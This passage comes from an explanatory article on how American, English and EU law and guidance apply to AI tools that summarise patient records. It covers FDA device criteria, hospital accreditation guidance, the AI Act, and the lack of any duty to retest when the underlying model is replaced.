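4. It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are binding law, but the FDA's guidance on how it interprets them, revised in January 2026, is not. The table applies the criteria to two invented summaries.

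| Criterion | "Off apixaban since 3 March after a stomach bleed" | "Breathless, ankles swollen; probable heart failure" |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met if the software reads only text | Met if the software reads only text |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to professionals | Contains no recommendation | Suggests a diagnosis |
| Basis open to review | Doctor can check the cited note | Doctor also needs to see why the software chose this diagnosis |

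The first summary does not clearly meet the third criterion, but that alone doesn't make the software a device. A product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and the maker of a plain summariser can say it only presents the record. Another part of the Act excludes software that stores or displays patient records, but not software meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment, and a summariser that picks 30 notes out of 500 does more than display them. The first summary is still probably outside device law, though much depends on the maker's claims, as in Britain.

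The software that wrote the second summary is more likely to count as a device. The FDA used to hold that software had to offer a list of options, not a single answer, to meet the third criterion. Under the January 2026 guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That policy may not cover the second summary, because kidney disease as well as heart failure can cause breathlessness and swollen ankles. The FDA can also reverse the policy without a new law, because it only concerns enforcement.

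The fourth criterion is the harder one for a language model to meet. Links to the notes show the doctor where "ankles swollen" came from, but not why the model suggested heart failure rather than kidney disease. The FDA expects the professional to have information about the software's logic, the data behind it and any relevant gaps in the patient's information. The criterion is even harder to meet in an emergency, when a doctor may have no time to review any of this. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so the maker of a summariser for patients can't rely on it.

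If a summariser is a device that needs FDA authorisation, its manufacturer has to decide whether each update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer must make a new submission, unless an authorised change control plan already covers the update. If a summariser is not a device, the FDA does not require testing before rollout or retesting after changes.

### American hospitals and record-system suppliers

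The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should find out how a vendor tested its tool and keep monitoring it once it is in use, with more effort where the risk is higher.

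The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. Such a certificate can show that a hospital has a committee, a policy and a monitoring process, but not that its current summaries are accurate.

A 2024 federal rule against discrimination in health care gives hospitals a narrower duty. Those that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision tools that could discriminate, for instance by race or sex, and to reduce that risk. The rule could cover a summariser that leaves out more for some groups of patients than for others, but it does not cover poor performance that affects all patients equally.

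Since January 2025, a federal rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to describe the predictive tools they supply, including the training data, the validation results and the schedule for updates and further validation. The rule covers software that learns from data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It is debatable whether a plain summary is any of these. In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop these disclosure requirements. The current rule requires a supplier to publish its validation schedule but does not require it to validate each new model before release. A hospital that wants a published schedule or validation before release would be safer to write it into the contract.

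### European device law and the AI Act

European device law also starts from the intended purpose. It sorts devices into four risk classes, and manufacturers of devices in the higher classes must involve a notified body, according to a Council of the EU document. A notified body is an independent organisation similar to a British Approved Body. The EU classifies software more strictly than Britain does. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in Class IIa or above. A summariser that might be a Class I device in Britain could therefore need a notified body in the EU.

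It is less clear whether a plain summariser is a device. Under the European guidance on software, a program that only stores, transmits or retrieves data is not a device. Summarising involves more than retrieval, but it need not have a medical purpose. Bristows found no definitive EU guidance even on scribes, although there have long been rumours that an expert committee was considering an example after a referral from Norway. The uncertainty extends to the United Kingdom because Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a scribe could be a device there but not in Great Britain.

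How the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats a summariser depends largely on that answer. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body. It also lists high-risk uses outside device law, including emergency triage, but summarising a patient's record is not on the list. The high-risk rules will therefore usually not apply to a summariser that is not a device, or is only a Class I device.

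The supplier of a high-risk summariser would have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and monitor the product in use. The hospital would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A substantial modification would require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules, unless the supplier had planned the change and included it in the first assessment.

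Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year. In December it also proposed that most of these rules should not apply directly to medical devices, which would instead be regulated mainly under device law.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for the businesses that build products on them. The supplier of a summariser should therefore be able to learn about a new model's capabilities and limits. The Act does not require the supplier to pass that information on to a hospital if the summariser is not high-risk.

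### The update that nobody has to test

The table shows what the law or the NHS standards would require if a record-system supplier replaced the model behind a plain chart summary and changed nothing else.

| | If the summariser is not a device | If it is a device |
|---|---|---|
| England | Supplier and hospital reassess the risk under standards they must "have regard to"; no set test | Manufacturer also reviews the change under device law, with an Approved Body from Class IIa upwards |
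| United States | No general federal duty to retest | Manufacturer decides whether the change needs a new FDA submission |
| European Union | No duty to retest under device law or the high-risk AI rules | Manufacturer reviews the change, and a notified body must approve significant changes to devices it has certified |

Plain summaries and most of the tools that hospitals get with their record systems most likely belong in the middle column. In the United States, a new model could start writing a hospital's summaries without anyone being legally required to check any of them against patients' records. In England, someone should at least reassess the risk, but they could do so without generating any summaries.

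Classifying these tools as medical devices would close only part of this gap. The duties in the right-hand column fall mainly on the manufacturer, which may test the new version on records very different from a particular hospital's. They also arise when the product changes. If cardiologists change how they record stopped drugs, the product stays the same, and the manufacturer's surveillance will pick up the resulting errors only if hospitals notice and report them.

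A contract can create the missing duty, for instance by requiring the supplier to test each new version on an agreed reference set and give the hospital the results before release. HTN reports that the British commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state which risk controls each side is responsible for, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after rollout. A single hospital may struggle to get such terms from a large vendor, but English trusts that buy scribes can now cite the July letter when they ask.
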